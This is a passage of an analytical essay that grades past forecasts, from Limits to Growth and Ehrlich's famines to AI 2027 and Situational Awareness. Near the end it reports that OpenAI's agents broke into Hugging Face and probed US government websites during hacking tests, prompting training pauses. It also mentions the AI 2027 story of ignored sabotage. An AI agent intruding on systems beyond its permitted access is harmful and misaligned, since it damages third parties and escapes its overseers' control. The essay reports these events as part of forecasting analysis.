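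Rates of change are a harder test than totals because they show a turning point earlier. The death rate had begun to rise in all four scenarios, but the actual death rate had not. People also had more food than in any of the scenarios. The model did not predict a collapse until later, so these errors are stronger evidence against its timing than against the collapse it predicted.

Economists such as Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price should rise, leading people to look for more, use less or switch to something else. A model without this offsetting response will make shortages look worse than they are. Branderhorst replies that some World3 scenarios assume perfect substitutes for every raw material and still end in collapse because of pollution. She adds that governments never introduced the higher taxes on scarce resources that Solow expected,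 and that they still subsidise fossil fuels heavily.

Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the team had assumed. He still expects growth to end, but now because of pollution, especially from greenhouse gases. Growth may really face several limits, any one of which is enough to stop it. But an author who keeps changing the cause can also keep predicting the same ending despite almost any evidence.

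*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to adjust the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data, which reduced the overall error by 18 per cent. In the adjusted version, pollution peaks about 50 years later than in "business as usual", and a shortage of raw materials again causes the collapse, between 2024 and 2030. Two studies using similar data thus favour different causes. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. One implies a labour force equal to 102 per cent of the working-age population, and another makes pollution take more than a century to have its effect, compared with 20 years in the original. A better fit only weakly supports the links in a model if it depends on values like these.

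Nebel and colleagues warn that the links between variables in World3 are valid only while the economy is growing. In a collapse, people would change how they work, trade and govern, but the model holds those relationships constant. World3 is famous for projecting a collapse, but its projections are least reliable there because a collapse would be a regime break.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made a much bolder forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), quotes the book's prologue, in which he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever emergency programmes anyone started. He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

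The world's population kept growing, but according to Nebel and colleagues the death rate did not rise again after 1964 until 2020. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) notes that the large famines Ehrlich predicted never came and that food supply per person has increased since the 1980s. Ehrlich correctly expected population growth but misjudged its effect because he underestimated how much more food the world could produce and distribute.

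Politics mattered too. An encyclopaedia article on *The Population Bomb* notes that India has had no recorded famine since it became a democracy, and cites the argument that countries with elections and a free press almost never suffer long famines. If so, population figures alone were not enough to predict where people would starve.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, forecasters sometimes say their warning prevented it. Ehrlich could not easily say this, because he had claimed that no programme would help. In a later review that the same article quotes, he and his wife Anne conceded that their scenarios were "way off", especially in their timing, and that they had underestimated the world system's resilience.

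### The bet with Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. If the five together cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

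Simon might well have lost the bet in another decade, though people often treat his win as proof that human ingenuity beats scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of the time. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* measured prices in hours of blue-collar work instead of dollars and found that Simon would have won 54 per cent of the time.

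The form of the bet may explain part of the difference. On a $200 stake in one metal, Ehrlich gains $200 if the price doubles but loses only $100 if it halves. If each of the five metals has an even chance of doubling or halving over ten years, independently of the others, he wins whenever at least two of them double, which happens 81 per cent of the time. The 98 periods that Kiel and colleagues counted also overlap. They contain only about ten separate decades, and ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38 per cent of the time.

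The long-run figures are more informative than any of these bets. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, yet Our World in Data finds that prices have barely changed. For these metals, then, the response that World3 leaves out has been strong enough to keep up with a century of growing demand.

Some shortages and dangers may not correct themselves as well as others. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on a list of other trends, but he refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that the first decade favoured Ehrlich and Schneider on the trends that could be measured properly. A miner can earn more by finding copper when it is scarce, but nobody earns more by keeping carbon dioxide out of the air unless a government arranges it. An author who expects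 a shortage or a danger to correct itself should be able to say who would profit from correcting it.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI that advances one year at a time. He later led the work on *AI 2027*. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him:

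| Prediction | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots come first, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then teams of AI agents | Technical | Right, and roughly in the years he gave |
| Capable AI assistants arrive by 2026 | Technical | Right |
| Developers train agents on games such as Diplomacy | Technical | Wrong; they used mathematics, coding and web research |
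| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industrial | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots in 2026 | Social | Too low; Kokotajlo says that billions do |
| The United States and China fight over chip exports in 2024 | Political | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| AI propaganda spreads widely from 2024 | Political | Much less than he expected, as far as anyone can tell |
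| Liberals and conservatives use separate technology by 2026 | Political | Wrong |

Kokotajlo says he predicted the technical steps by asking what developers could obviously do next with what they already had, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He was wrong about chips because he misjudged how long new factories would take. High demand led companies to plan them, but nearly all ran late. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counts seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, none of which could make the most advanced chips.

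The political story failed for a different reason. Kokotajlo extended a trend in company politics that reversed within a few years, and tied it to AI, which had little to do with it. In 2021 he thought large technology companies leaned left and were using moderation to influence public debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI until conservatives quit their platforms and built their own internet. Instead, the companies began to moderate less, some moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Some users did move to politically distinct sites, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but Kokotajlo accepts that AI was not needed for this.

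*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* independently scores 35 predictions from the essay for 2022 to 2024, judging 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was fully right fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, but this impression came from skimming them.

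The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author. Some predictions were too vague to grade strictly. For example, "The hype is building" would likely have been true in most years. Kokotajlo says his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were.

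People also remember this essay because it did well. *2025 in AI predictions* lists many forecasts that did badly. One was that an AI would score 75 per cent on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2 per cent. If 100 people each write a storyline that has a 5 per cent chance of looking impressive five years later, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will, and people will discuss that one. Kokotajlo's record is still some reason to take him seriously, particularly on technical matters, because he had described several transitions before most people thought about them, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the politics in his next story.

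### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own storyline, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It scored progress on each measure as a percentage of the pace in the story, so 50 per cent means that progress was half as fast. The overall score was about 65 per cent.

That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The average of the 15 individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The results differ because 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had scored 100 per cent, the other eight would have averaged 53 per cent. The team sensibly emphasises the category average, although it is lower, because in its view the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. By August 2026 the project's overall figure had risen to about 75 per cent.

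A single figure hides how far the drivers had separated:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI R&D uplift at the end of 2025 | Well above its level at the start of the story | About what the team had originally assumed for the start |
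| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the story, the best AI earns its owner a lot of revenue, makes the company enormously valuable and speeds up its research. In 2025, the revenue came slightly earlier than in the story, but the research gains did not. Companies can evidently sell a lot of AI before it speeds up their own research much, so strong revenue is poor evidence that a takeoff is near.

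The uplift matters most, because everything in the story after early 2027 depends on it, but it is also one of the hardest things to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a true doubling would speed up research as a whole by much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A reader commented below the grading that the trial is a reason to distrust such self-reports. The low score for uplift came mainly from the team lowering its estimate for early 2025, so it partly reflects that correction as well as how fast the uplift grew.

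Two of the other scores also depend on how they are measured. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the team's central model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph the team first published, which contained an error. Flaws in the test may partly explain the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that most had checks that rejected correct solutions.

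The team calculated that if events from April 2025 onwards unfold at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which shifts the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, and without allowing for that slower growth, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to late 2028.

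Stretching the calendar this way assumes that every driver slows equally, but the scores show that they did not. Political dates stay fixed, so on the team's adjusted timeline Americans would elect a new president in November 2028, during or just before the takeoff.

### The miss in *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the American government would start its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. A June 2026 scorecard, which grew out of the comments on an evaluation called *How did Leo do?*, grades eight of his claims. It rates three as on track, including very rapid growth in AI spending, and one as wrong. It lists AGI by 2027 and the government project as still open, and the other two claims as too early to judge.

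It rates as wrong Aschenbrenner's claim that openly available models would fade while the best companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were about three to six months behind the leading private ones, at a fraction of the price. Much of his political argument depended on this claim. He wanted American companies to guard their models and algorithms like state secrets because he thought secrecy would turn their greater computing power into a lasting national advantage.

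How serious the miss is depends on how one reads his prediction. The very best models are still private, as he expected, so the grader had to decide that his argument required more than that. One reader objected that open models were too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The grader replied that if a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, secrecy delays access to the technology but does not prevent it.

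Neither considered that a smaller gap could make the race more intense. In *AI 2027*, the American government refuses to slow down because its Chinese rival is only a few months behind. So Aschenbrenner may have been wrong about how quickly the technology would spread and still turn out to be right about the rivalry.

The scorecard has its own weaknesses. Its maker runs a website devoted to it and disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did a substantial part of the research and drafting. He notes that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard tends to favour numbers over the strategic claims that may matter more.

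### Developers and governments in 2026

In *AI 2027*, fear of losing the race overrides every reason to slow down. The decisive vote takes place in late 2027, so it is too early to judge this prediction, but some events in 2026 tested whether the same fear would prevent a slowdown in milder circumstances.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI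 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

This is evidence against the strongest version of the link. If OpenAI was no more than two months ahead, a two-week pause could erase a quarter of its lead, but it paused anyway. In the story, OpenBrain sees signs of sabotage and carries on. But the real pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI began releasing its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, between them. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), so OpenAI was not the only company to lose time. A company might behave differently if a foreign rival had just stolen its best model.

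Carlsmith expected small accidents to serve as warnings, while Soares doubted that the world would act on them. The developers' behaviour in 2026 fits Carlsmith's view better, but the American government's behaviour fits Soares's. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The president in *AI 2027* likewise sides with the leading developer against regulation. The accord falls far short of the government project that Aschenbrenner forecast, although his deadline has not passed.

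China's part in the story is harder to judge. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. The public-private partnerships that the British Government Office for Science described in June are a step towards nationalisation but fall well short of it.

Political forecasts often combine a government's action with someone else's reaction, and graders can be generous when only the action occurs. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had forecast that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued an order against such laws, but the report had found no such ruling by the time it went to press, and it marked the prediction as partly right. The forecast required both the order and the ruling, so on the evidence available it had failed.

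On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement to talk is mild evidence against *AI 2027*, in which American diplomats ignore a Chinese treaty proposal. But it sets no limits, and it followed a summit where the two presidents also had trade and military disputes to discuss. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the summer's incidents contributed to the agreement.

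The same events would fit the opening of *Augmented Growth*, the British scenario in which dangerous incidents lead to shared safety standards. The race and agreement storylines have not yet diverged enough for anyone to tell them apart, as was the case with the four versions of *The Limits to Growth* before 2020. The two storylines would diverge once one government asked the other to accept inspections of its data centres or a limit on training.
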